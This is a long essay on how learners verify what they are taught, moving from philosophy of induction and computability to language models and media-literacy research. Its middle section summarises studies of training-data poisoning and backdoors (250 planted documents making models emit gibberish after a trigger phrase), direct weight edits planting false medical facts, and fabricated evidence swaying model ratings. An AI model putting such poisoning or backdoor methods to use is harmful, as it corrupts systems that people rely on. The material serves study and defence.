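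A review of Adrian Currie's *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the philosopher's view that new technology and theories can turn old remains into new traces. Turner accepts that he lost his bet, but he denies that one success justifies general optimism. He thinks that how much people can know about the past is an empirical question. As a safer bet, he predicts that nobody will find out exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit, because only a tiny percentage of any species ends up as fossils. He also bets that nobody will find out whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago. Tree rings might show that the period was wet, which would change the odds a little, but they wouldn't show whether it rained on a particular morning.

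Some belief systems make claims about past events for which learners have no usable evidence. Suppose a religious teacher is said to have told a companion a secret, and his followers wrote it down 200 years later. If they would have written the same thing whether or not he said it, their text is no evidence either way. Perhaps the sound of his voice left physical traces. Lewis's thesis requires only that such traces exist, even if they are too small or scattered for any human to decode.

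The word "unbridgeable" fits an event of this kind but not an eruption that buried a town in the same century, so Valiant's example works only for some old events.

### Claims about every case and about the future

Turner's bet about the rain is also a claim about all the evidence anyone will ever find, which nobody can examine in full. Taught rules, too, often cover more cases than anyone can examine. The hiker who checked 299 trees could rule out an error rate of 1%, but her friend's rule might still fail for one tree in a million.

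The twentieth-century philosopher Karl Popper concluded that a single observation can refute a universal claim, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of observations can prove it. Two centuries earlier, Hume had raised the deeper problem that past observations are evidence about future ones only if the future resembles the past. The obvious reason to think it does is that it always has, but that argument already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

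By contrast, claims that something exists or will eventually happen can be proved but not refuted. A saviour's arrival would prove the claim "A saviour will come one day", but no amount of waiting could refute it. "Everyone has a soulmate somewhere" combines a universal claim with an existence claim, so no finite set of observations could prove or refute it. Refutation is also less decisive in practice than Popper's rule suggests, because every test depends on background beliefs.

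One reply to Hume and Popper is that learners can do without proof if they have probability. Let c be the chance the hiker gives, before looking, to the rule having no exceptions, and suppose she spreads the rest evenly over all possible error rates. After n trees that all fit the rule, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{no exceptions}) = \frac{c}{c + \dfrac{1-c}{n+1}}$$

A learner who starts out 50% sure of a universal rule about trees should be 99.7% sure of it after checking 299 trees that all fit. If she starts out 1% sure, the same trees raise her confidence to 75%. If she starts at zero, she stays at zero however many trees she checks. After 299 trees, she should still be 99.7% sure that the next one will fit, but only 50% sure that the next 300 all will. Finite checks can therefore strongly support a universal rule, as long as the learner gave it some chance at the start.

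Valiant treats PAC learning as a way to make the old problem of induction mathematically precise. PAC learning never guarantees that a learned rule will always be right, and even its weaker guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the examples. Hume's argument applies to this assumption.

Probability doesn't help with every rival claim either. "Lilies poison cats" and "lilies poison cats until 2040 and are harmless afterwards" predict the same observations until 2040. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an example about emeralds. A cat owner will sensibly prefer the simpler rule, but none of her observations so far favours it over the other. She can at least compare them in 2040. A learner who waits can check most predictions with a date, unlike claims about a conversation that left no trace.

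Universal claims are unverifiable mainly in the sense that nobody can be certain of them, including the teacher, who hasn't checked every case either. They give little support to calling the gap "unbridgeable", because the evidence for them can keep improving. Mathematics is an exception, since a finite proof can cover infinitely many numbers.

### Procedures that supposedly never fail

Suppose a teacher gives a student a computer program and tells her that it doubles any whole number. She can't test every number. She also can't rely on a general method for checking whether any given program always doubles its input, because Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no such method exists.

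The proof builds on Turing's 1936 result that no method can tell in every case whether a program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

Suppose the student had a perfect checker for doubling and wanted to know whether a program P ever stops. She could write a new program that takes a number x, runs P, ignores the result, and then outputs 2x. This program doubles every number correctly if P stops, but never answers if P runs for ever. She could therefore find out whether P stops by running the checker on the new program, yet Turing proved that no method can do this for every P. A similar argument rules out a perfect checker for any property of what programs compute, rather than how they are written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

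A learner may be able to check a program her teacher gave her. If it is a single line that adds x to itself, she can see that it doubles x. For a longer program, her teacher could supply a proof for her to check by machine. But a program checker that never gives a wrong verdict will sometimes stop without a verdict or run forever.

She can also avoid the theorem by accepting only restricted kinds of program. A program without loops always stops. A checklist with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a computer can quickly try them all. A program with loops but a fixed amount of memory can be in only so many states. If it takes no further input, it will run for ever once it returns to an earlier state, so in principle she can wait for it either to stop or to repeat a state. With just 300 bits of memory, though, it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so this check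 may take far too long. Under cryptographic assumptions, even someone who can examine every part of a trained machine-learning model has no practical way to detect some kinds of tampering with it.

Rice's theorem doesn't quite fit any of the three meanings. A program's text determines what it will do, so the student isn't missing any evidence, but no single method can work out the answer from every text. The theorem supports Valiant's claim that the gap is fundamentally difficult to overcome more than it supports his claim that part of it is unbridgeable. His educable learner can take in any program by instruction, but an engineer can't add a module that correctly certifies all of them. Valiant doesn't make this argument, though it comes from the same theory of computation he uses to define instruction.

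The theorem also applies only to what programs compute. Whether a first-aid procedure ever fails depends on how human bodies respond to it, so a proof about the steps can't settle that.

### Checking one's own ability to check

All these checks rely on the learner's senses, memory and reasoning. The American philosopher William Alston argued in 1986 that she can't show these to be reliable without using them. Suppose she tests her eyesight by counting how often it has been right. She notes that on Monday she seemed to see a cup, and there was a cup. But she knows the cup was there only because she looked again, touched it or heard someone else say so.

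When a learner argues that her senses are reliable, that conclusion isn't one of her premises, but she has to rely on her senses to accept the premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity. She faces the same problem with memory and reasoning. To check a memory against her diary, she has to remember that the diary is hers, and to defend a rule of logic, she has to reason.

Alston saw some value in arguments that rely on the senses to show that the senses are reliable. He allowed that if a learner's senses are in fact reliable, she may be justified in believing the premises and therefore the conclusion. But he objected that a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball in the same way, by looking into it to confirm what he had seen there before.

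A learner has to use her senses to test them, but this circular test still gives her some evidence that they work, because they could fail it. A straight stick half in water looks bent and feels straight, which shows that sight or touch is wrong about it. If her senses disagreed like this all the time, she would have good reason to distrust them. But no evidence she could get would reveal an error that affected all her abilities consistently, because everything would seem to her just as it does now.

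A learner cannot verify that all her own abilities are reliable, because she has nothing outside them to compare them with. This is a problem for all knowledge, not for instruction in particular, and even a hermit who never had a teacher would face it. A learner can still compare what a teacher says with what she sees. If she had to prove her eyes reliable before a check could count, nobody would ever have verified anything, and a student who measured an interference pattern would be no better off than one who copied the answer. Valiant's distinction between verifying a belief and choosing one makes sense only if learners may take their own abilities for granted when they check.

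### Which limits people and machines share

Neither people nor machines can verify claims about an event that left no usable trace. Machines may do better where the traces are faint but numerous. A machine could read 487,000 independent stories about a village's founder, if that many existed, while no historian could. It could also look for patterns in physical remains that a person would miss.

Neither a person nor a machine can verify a universal claim by testing some of its cases, although a machine can usually test more. Even a billion random cases without a failure wouldn't rule out a single exception. A machine also couldn't know any better than a cat owner whether lilies will stop being poisonous to cats in 2040.

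Rice's theorem applies to every computer, but it applies to people only if a computer could in principle do whatever they do when they check a program. Most computer scientists assume it could. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding goes beyond computation, but nobody has found a person who can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

An engineer can make a machine accept only procedures that are written in a restricted language and come with a proof it can check. This would protect the machine from one kind of false teaching, and it would be hard to protect a person in the same way. But the machine would also reject sound procedures that nobody had proved, including most of what people teach one another, so it would be much less educable.

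Epistemic circularity also applies to machines. An engineer can test a robot's camera against a ruler, just as an optician can test a patient's eyes against a chart, but both have to trust their own eyes to read the result.

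## Language models as learners from text

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Nearly everything it learns this way is testimony. For example, it may correctly complete "Lilies are poisonous to…" with "cats", but only because people wrote about cats that lilies had poisoned.

### Who chooses what a machine reads

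In 2024 Valiant could treat belief choice in machines mainly as a future problem, because people still picked what most machines learned from. He wrote that a machine running on its own would need "carefully crafted belief choice policies" and might cope badly with a complex world if these failed. He told Carroll that making machines educable would leave people with even more to decide, since it is easy to educate machines, and humans, "to do things you don't want done".

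Even in training, developers choose whole collections of text and filter them by machine, because there is too much for people to check sentence by sentence. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 6,500 years to read them all. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that much of the text comes from the public web, where outsiders can change it.

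Systems that search the web fit Valiant's description less well. When a user asks a question, such a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. No trainer has seen these documents. The developer can pick the search engine and block some sites, but doesn't control what the remaining sites publish. A model that reads a rule in one of these documents and applies it in its next sentence is also doing something very like learning by instruction, the second of Valiant's three pillars. Valiant thought that language models had only the first, learning from examples.

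Some systems also save notes from one conversation and read them in later ones. A false claim can then outlast the web page it came from, and a note that doesn't record its source looks the same whether that source was a medical journal or a prank. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a safeguard that records where memories came from and what the user has approved. In tests, it blocked every unauthorised action while the records were intact, but 8.8% of attacks succeeded with a 10% rate of forged approvals.

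Valiant's remark therefore still applies fairly well to training, at least at the level of whole sources, but not to what many of these systems read once they are in use.

### False claims with convincing evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model reads convincing evidence for a false claim. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 4,800 false claims based on news articles from eight subject areas. A third were plainly false, a third mixed true and false details, and a third differed only subtly from the article. GPT-4.1 also wrote evidence for each claim and revised it to remove conflicts with well-known facts.

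Other models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Wan and colleagues call this rating the model's belief, though it is only a number the model outputs. The table gives the average ratings for the subtlest claims.

| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
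| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Without evidence, every model leaned towards rejecting the false claims, and the first drafts changed this very little. GPT-5's belief ratings fell slightly with them. The revised evidence raised every average rating above the midpoint of 3. Across all three kinds of claim, ratings rose by an average of 93%, though the percentage would be larger if the scale started at 0.

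The false evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's in a test with 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

These results don't show that the models are more gullible than people. Human experts who read the evidence judged 89.5% of it credible, and a reader with no other information should become more confident in a claim after reading credible evidence for it. The averages also cover only false claims. If the models would have raised their ratings even more for true claims with genuine evidence, they could still distinguish true claims from false ones to some extent.

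Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to mislead, because Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher ratings than the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. But its ratings were already higher before it read any evidence, and on the subtlest claims they rose by less (1.29 points compared with 1.79). There is better evidence that reasoning makes a model easier to mislead. Qwen-turbo's initial ratings were about the same with and without step-by-step reasoning, but its final ratings were 23% higher with it. Wan and colleagues think that reasoning may lead a model to favour coherent evidence over what it learned in training. However, they tested the effect of reasoning on only one model.

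They also tried a defence in which another model warned the first about the likely intent behind the evidence before the first model read it. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B lowered it only to 3.51. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it had also written the evidence.

In a test meant to show that a model can recognise the intent, GPT-5 sorted pieces of evidence by whether they supported or opposed the claim, and it classed about 99% as supporting it. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 recognised the intent. The warnings may only make a model more suspicious of everything it reads, and people who are this suspicious of speakers reject many true statements.

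### A few documents among millions

False evidence in a prompt affects one conversation, but altered training text can affect everyone who uses the model. Souly and colleagues measured how much altered text it takes to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text.

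The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training text. At 0.1%, the share in one earlier study, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest models.

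Smaller experiments gave similar results. The number of altered documents, rather than their share, mainly determined whether a model switched from English to German after a trigger. The same was true of altered examples in the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

A learner aiming for at most 10% error can in principle tolerate far more planted examples than this, since Kearns and Li proved a limit of about 9%. The two results are compatible because that limit concerns a learner's error rate over the cases it normally meets. A model that fails only after a phrase that ordinary users never type can have a very low average error rate and still fail whenever someone deliberately types that phrase.

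Producing gibberish on cue is also different from having a false belief. The trigger phrase presumably appeared nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. But many pages would contradict a planted claim that lilies are safe for cats. Perhaps 250 documents would be enough to plant a false claim about a rare drug that few people have written about, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that.

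In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights (parameters), and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The errors appeared in the model's answers, while its performance on other biomedical tasks stayed the same. Because the researchers edited the model directly, this is only weak evidence of how easily false *text* misleads a model. But a hospital that tested such a model on general medical questions could miss its false answers to particular ones. For some kinds of tampering, inspecting the weights wouldn't help either.

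### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model would be better protected if it learned more from sources that had proved reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary training can produce a weak version of this. They gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each sentence introducing an alias began with one of two random strings that acted as source names. One source's sentences always agreed with the rest of the training text, and the other's never did.

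The researchers then trained the model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, on new aliases from both sources. This time nothing else in the text showed which source was right. The model's answers about these aliases followed the reliable source more often. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs, and larger in bigger models.

The model had in effect formed a crude track record for each source, with some of the usual drawbacks. When the better source was usually but not always right, the model could absorb that source's false statements more readily than the worse source's true ones. The effect also disappeared when a sentence gave the person's name before the alias. In one test, the model learned more from a source that was new to it than from the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. Real web pages seldom carry such a consistent label, so this is stronger evidence that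 training can teach a model to weigh sources than that it usually does.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied what models do when given sources that contradict each other. They tested 13 models from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how the attribution changed the probability the model gave to each answer.

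Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. The sources were fictional and had no track record, so the models were ranking them by type, much as a layperson relies on credentials. Schuster and colleagues assume that models pick up this ranking from human writing, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the models have a policy for choosing what to believe that nobody designed.

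Repetition reversed this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. The shift was about 34 points when two different users each presented the same table. Naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. A second independent source would have been a good reason to switch, but the models responded mainly to the second copy of the text, whoever it came from.

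People are prone to a similar fault, the illusory truth effect, but a developer can try to train it out of a model. In most cases, telling the models to ignore repetition helped but did not solve the problem. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this training reduced the effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

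The models also tended not to suspend judgement. When two tables conflicted and neither named a source, the right answer was "Can't be answered", but seven of the 13 models gave this option less than 3% of the probability. Asking a model which of two sources was more credible did not reliably show how it would treat them. In 38 of 195 comparisons, its reply significantly favoured one source and its behaviour the other.

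The models in these experiments had to choose from a short list without reasoning step by step, and larger systems that can reason and search may do better. In the one small test reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking gpt-oss-20b to judge how trustworthy each document was before it answered questions about common misconceptions raised its score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### What an automated verdict rests on

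Developers can also attach a separate checker to a model instead of relying on the model's choice of sources. Some checkers are programs with fixed rules, and others are language models. Yin's August 2026 paper proposes grading each checker by its anchor, meaning what its verdict ultimately depends on.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model's own judgement | Nothing | A model rereads its answer and approves it |
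| 1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem | The answer fits the rule | A program checks the format of a date |
| 2 | An independent fact or measurement | The proposed answer is correct | A program puts a proposed solution into an equation |
| 3 | A formal system that can settle one property | Nothing is missing, for that property | A program works out every solution and compares the lists |
| 4 | A formal system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within the domain | A compiler rules out a whole class of memory errors |
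| 5 | A method for every possible claim | Everything | None, because it is impossible |

Level 3 differs from level 2 in checking that an answer is complete as well as correct. In one of Yin's tests, a problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, but a model gave only 2. A checker that substituted 2 into the equation accepted the answer because it did not test 0, while a checker that worked out all the solutions rejected it.

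According to Yin, claims about the world can't rise above level 2 because no formal system covers everything that might bear on them. A checker could compare "lilies poison cats" with veterinary records, but it couldn't prove that it had found every exception.

A higher level doesn't mean greater accuracy. Yin tested two level 0 checks against attacks on a system. The check on incoming messages stopped every attack, while the check on the system's replies stopped none. In another test, a model solved all 20 mathematics problems in a set, but only 13 to 16 when Yin made it split each problem into parts for a verifier to check. The verifier checked the parts well, but the model often gave it the wrong ones.

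Yin also argues that a second language model doesn't count as an independent anchor, since models built in similar ways may make the same mistakes. On that view, the warnings about intent that Wan and colleagues tested would be level 0. But Yin didn't measure how often related models make the same mistakes.

The scale doesn't show whether the anchor itself is right. A level 3 checker can show that a property holds, but someone still has to decide whether it was the right property to check. Yin admits that this "is itself an anchor question, one level up". The same regress arises when a learner asks Carly whether to trust Bill about Alice. Yin thinks the regress can end in a proof checker, a definition, or an agreed standard such as a unit of length.

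Yin's own evidence for the scale is also only weakly tied to human judgment. Language models that applied the scale to about 50 checking schemes agreed well with one another, scoring between 0.77 and 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less well with Yin (0.43 to 0.55), and no independent human raters have applied it. Yin accepts that agreement among models shows only that they apply the scale consistently.

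### Where machines differ from people

Machines could run far more checks than people. At one second per check, a machine would get through the 7,300 claims a student hears in a year in about two hours. That speed is assumed, not measured in any system, and the estimate doesn't account for what each check involves. If the machine only compares each claim with other web pages, it is mostly choosing which sources to believe.

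A good policy is also easier to pass on between machines than between people. A developer who has trained one model to ignore repetition can copy it exactly, whereas a school has to teach each pupil separately, and some will forget. Schuster and colleagues measured the improvement in one small model, and copies of that model would share it because they are identical software.

Copying spreads errors as well. Suppose that a false claim has a chance *s* of exploiting a flaw that all copies share, and that otherwise each copy has a chance *q* of missing it independently. The chance that all *n* copies miss it is

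$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss it}) = s + (1-s)\,q^{\,n}$$

If *s* and *q* are both 5%, a single copy misses just under 10% of false claims. Five copies together still miss 5%, as would a million copies. Five checkers with the same individual error rate but independent errors would together miss only about one false claim in 113,000.

Nobody in these studies measured *s*, but Schuster and colleagues found that repetition swayed all 13 of their models in the same direction, so even models from different families can share a weakness. The experiment doesn't show whether people's errors are more varied. People also repeat one another's mistakes, as villages do when they copy a story about a founder.

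The last difference, contact with the world, also rests on argument rather than measurement. A language model that can run programs can test a claim about a program directly, without relying on anyone's word, and an instrument could give it a temperature. For most other claims, its tools return more text. A person who follows a bad cake recipe sees that the cake is flat, but a model that recommended the recipe gets evidence against it only if someone writes to complain.

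## Attempts to narrow the gap by education and shared checking

Social media companies, civic groups and government agencies encourage people to check suspicious news by searching online. But searching rarely lets readers test a story directly. They mostly find other people's accounts of the same event, so they have more sources to choose from but must still decide whom to believe.

### Searching for a false story

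Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with Americans. Participants and six professional fact-checkers judged the same popular news articles. An article counted as false or misleading if that was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of participants who called an article true.

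| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| New articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| The same articles three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| New articles, separate groups, with the search results recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

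Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. In the first, it raised the share who believed them from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

Aslett and colleagues think the cause is a data void, a topic or phrase for which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. Reputable outlets may never cover a false story, and fact-checkers may take weeks to reach it, if they ever do. Low-quality sites copy the story from one another, so a reader who finds it on four of them may think she has four independent confirmations.

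In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google showed each participant. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones. Belief in false articles rose among participants for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign the results at random. Even participants who saw very reliable results were no less likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

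The wording of a search also affected whether it returned unreliable sources. One article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that put "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" alone never did. About 9% of all searches repeated an article's headline or web address. These returned an unreliable source 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. When the researchers left out the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%.

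Whether searching does more good than harm depends on how many of the articles people look up are false. Suppose a reader searches about 1,000 articles, 900 of them true. She would believe about 135 more true articles and 11 more false ones if searching had the same effect as in the last experiment, but only 19 more true and 7 more false if it had the same effect as in the second. If half the articles were false, the second experiment's figures would give her 11 more true beliefs and 36 more false ones. People probably search more often when a story looks suspicious, which makes the less favourable mix more likely.

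### Children who have heard nonsense

Another approach is to make learners more willing to test claims themselves. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, asked 60 children aged four to six to judge ten statements about animals. Half heard only true statements, while the rest also heard some false ones, which most of them could identify.

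The children then heard that all zorpies, a kind of cartoon alien, have exactly three eyes under their glasses. Before deciding whether this was true, they could look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies. Those who had heard only true statements about animals checked 2.17 zorpies on average, and the others checked 6.63. In a second experiment with 62 children, the statements looked like search results and came in different voices. The more false statements the children heard, the more zorpies they checked, and the effect was especially strong in the seven-year-olds.

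More checking helps when a claim has exceptions. If four of the 20 zorpies lacked a third eye, a child who checked two would have a 37% chance of finding at least one of them, and a child who checked seven would have an 85% chance. But the claim was true in both experiments, so the extra checks found nothing wrong. Orticio and colleagues showed only by simulation that extra checks would have helped if the claim had been false.

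This is the clearest evidence here of a way to get learners to verify more. A teacher could use it by putting a few obvious mistakes in a lesson and telling pupils to look out for them. However, the children could see the answer by pressing a button, and they checked straight after hearing the false statements. A pupil who becomes more suspicious of a chemistry textbook still needs a laboratory to check its claims. The method also needs errors that the learner can recognise, which are hard to provide in a subject she has just started.

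Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, similarly predicts that adults may learn less about judging claims from an AI assistant that is always right than from one they know makes mistakes, because they have little reason to examine the evidence themselves. So far he has tested this only in simulations. He also cites a randomised experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse in an exam without it than students who had practised without one.

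### Looking up the author

Professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar web page almost at once to see what others say about its author. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) named this habit in *Lateral Reading*. Scientific American's *Schoolkids Are Falling Victim to Disinformation and Conspiracy Fantasies* describes a comparison of ten fact-checkers, ten history professors and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The professors and students mostly judged a site by exploring it, and manipulative sites often fooled them. The fact-checkers, who opened new tabs and searched for information about the site, were not fooled.

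A student might find a page where the "Feline Health Institute" recommends garlic for cats. The page has a smart logo, footnotes and a list of doctors, but its author could have added these even if the advice was bad. A search for the institute may show that it sells garlic capsules. Instead of teaching students to search for the source, many schools have taught checklists such as the CRAAP test, which asks about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* points out that such lists encourage students to keep reading the original page closely.

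Lateral reading helps a student choose better sources, but it doesn't let her verify the claim itself, since she still hasn't tested what garlic does to cats. It may also help her avoid data voids, because she searches for the author rather than the story's wording. In the recorded searches, participants with better digital skills were less likely to paste in a headline, though this doesn't show that teaching the skills would have the same effect.

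Students can learn to read laterally fairly quickly. In one college civics course, 136 students were taught lateral reading and 94 took the usual course. Those taught lateral reading were more likely to use it afterwards and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* also reports significant gains among students in an urban school district.

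Canada's CTRL-F programme teaches lateral reading to middle and high school students. According to CTRL-F's *The Evidence*, students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% afterwards, and the share who gave meaningful background information rose from 9% to 50%. The programme reports that the skills had lasted when students were tested again six weeks later. These are its own before-and-after figures, so they may include gains from practice with the test. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, covers 2,278 students on the course, but only 316 were in classes with a matched comparison group. Pavlounis and Davis (2023), who are on the staff of CIVIX, the charity behind the programme, accept that lateral reading alone won't solve the problem of misinformation.

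Much shorter lessons can also have some effect. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* tested a list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the United States but not in India. The tips had no effect in a largely rural area of northern India, and where they worked, they also made people somewhat less willing to believe mainstream headlines.

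Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* reports that an hour of in-person training during the 2019 elections did not significantly improve Indian adults' average ability to identify false stories. A later, longer course in the Indian state of Bihar was more successful. *Countering misinformation* describes this trial, which covered 583 villages and more than 13,500 students aged 13 to 18. Students in some villages took four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks, while those in other villages learned English, according to The Wire's *Can media literacy help battle misinformation*. The students who took the course became better at telling true health information from false. They were still better at it four months later, and the improvement extended to political claims. The length of the course may explain why the two trials had different results, but so may the learners'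 age or the subject.

Trattner notes that in studies measuring how long training against false claims works, most effects faded within weeks or months. One exception was teaching people rules for judging claims about medical treatments, which still helped a year later.

Teaching suspicion can also go too far. Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project told Scientific American that some courses may backfire by making students more cynical, so that they see "all kinds of nefarious motives" everywhere. A student who distrusts every source will believe fewer lies but also reject many truths, as overly suspicious hearers do in the lie-detection figures.

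### What critical thinking courses can teach

Levy thinks most critical thinking courses teach the wrong skills. They usually teach students to recognise bad arguments, such as attacking a speaker instead of his claim, and biases, such as noticing only what confirms one's views. He finds limited evidence that this improves reasoning outside the classroom or helps people identify misinformation. Many researchers blame the problem of transfer, meaning students don't apply a skill beyond the setting where they learned it.

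Levy blames a "mistaken individualism". He argues that people usually need no special training to assess the claims they can check alone, and that no amount of training would let them verify the harder ones alone. For example, finding out whether vaccines do more good than harm takes data on enormous numbers of people, which knowing the names of fallacies doesn't provide.

A learner can sometimes check whether reported evidence supports a conclusion without gathering the evidence herself. In an example from Trattner, an advertisement says that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial was in trained athletes. A reader who has learned to ask whether the people studied resemble the people the claim is about will see that the trial doesn't settle the matter. She still trusts the report of the trial, but she has checked whether it supports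 the advertisement's claim. She can ask the same question about claims for a reading app or a diet.

People seldom notice when a rule applies unless prompted. Trattner suggests practising with questions that require learners to use the rule. For example, a teacher could ask which change to a trial of a drink would alter the right conclusion. A student can't answer that by copying someone else's verdict on the drink.

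Defenders of critical thinking courses can also point to measured gains. In a 2015 review, Philip Abrami and his colleagues combined 341 results from studies of critical thinking instruction and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations on standardised tests, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. The tests measure how well students reason about material in front of them, so the gain doesn't show that they will make better judgements about vaccines. Levy's argument is strongest for questions like that one, where there is too much evidence for anyone to examine. It is weakest when a reader is checking a doubtful conclusion in a short report.

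### Teaching people to argue together

Levy would have people argue in groups instead of doing the usual exercises. People often miss flaws in arguments whose conclusions they accept. For example, most people judge this argument valid: all animals need water, dogs need water, therefore dogs are animals. They would probably notice the mistake if the same reasoning concluded that roses are animals. People who disagree are motivated to find flaws in one another's reasoning.

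His main example is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people solve the task alone, but about 70% succeed in groups.

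Some groups must include a person who already knows the answer and convinces the others. If groups succeeded only this way, a group of five would succeed about 41% of the time, and it would take 11 or 12 people to reach 70%. So unless the groups were that large, some of them probably found the answer by arguing. But the right answer to this problem is easy to recognise once someone explains it. Five beginners arguing about quantum mechanics can't recognise the right answer as easily, and might persuade one another of a wrong one.

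Levy reports some evidence that students who practise arguing in groups later reason better on their own, though he says the effects are relatively small. He wants groups to contain people with different perspectives and biases, but not people so opposed on basic values that they stop respecting one another. Such practice helps a group verify answers it can test by reasoning, but doesn't give it any new observations.

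Levy also proposes teaching a more realistic picture of science. If students imagine scientists as lone geniuses who care only about truth, they may stop trusting science when they learn that researchers compete for grants, depend on one another's word and sometimes behave badly. He would also teach students that some findings are much more secure than others. He considers evolution as well established as the date the First World War ended. He thinks it very likely, but less certain, that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and he says there is no consensus on what explains consciousness.

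Lessons about how science works could help students choose sources by teaching them to ask how long a large and varied group of people has worked on a claim. The lessons would also give students a reason to care less about who wins a debate, since the reliability of a well-tested finding doesn't depend on a scientist's debating skill. But Levy cites no trial in which such lessons changed what students believed, and learning about the failings of science might make some students trust it less.

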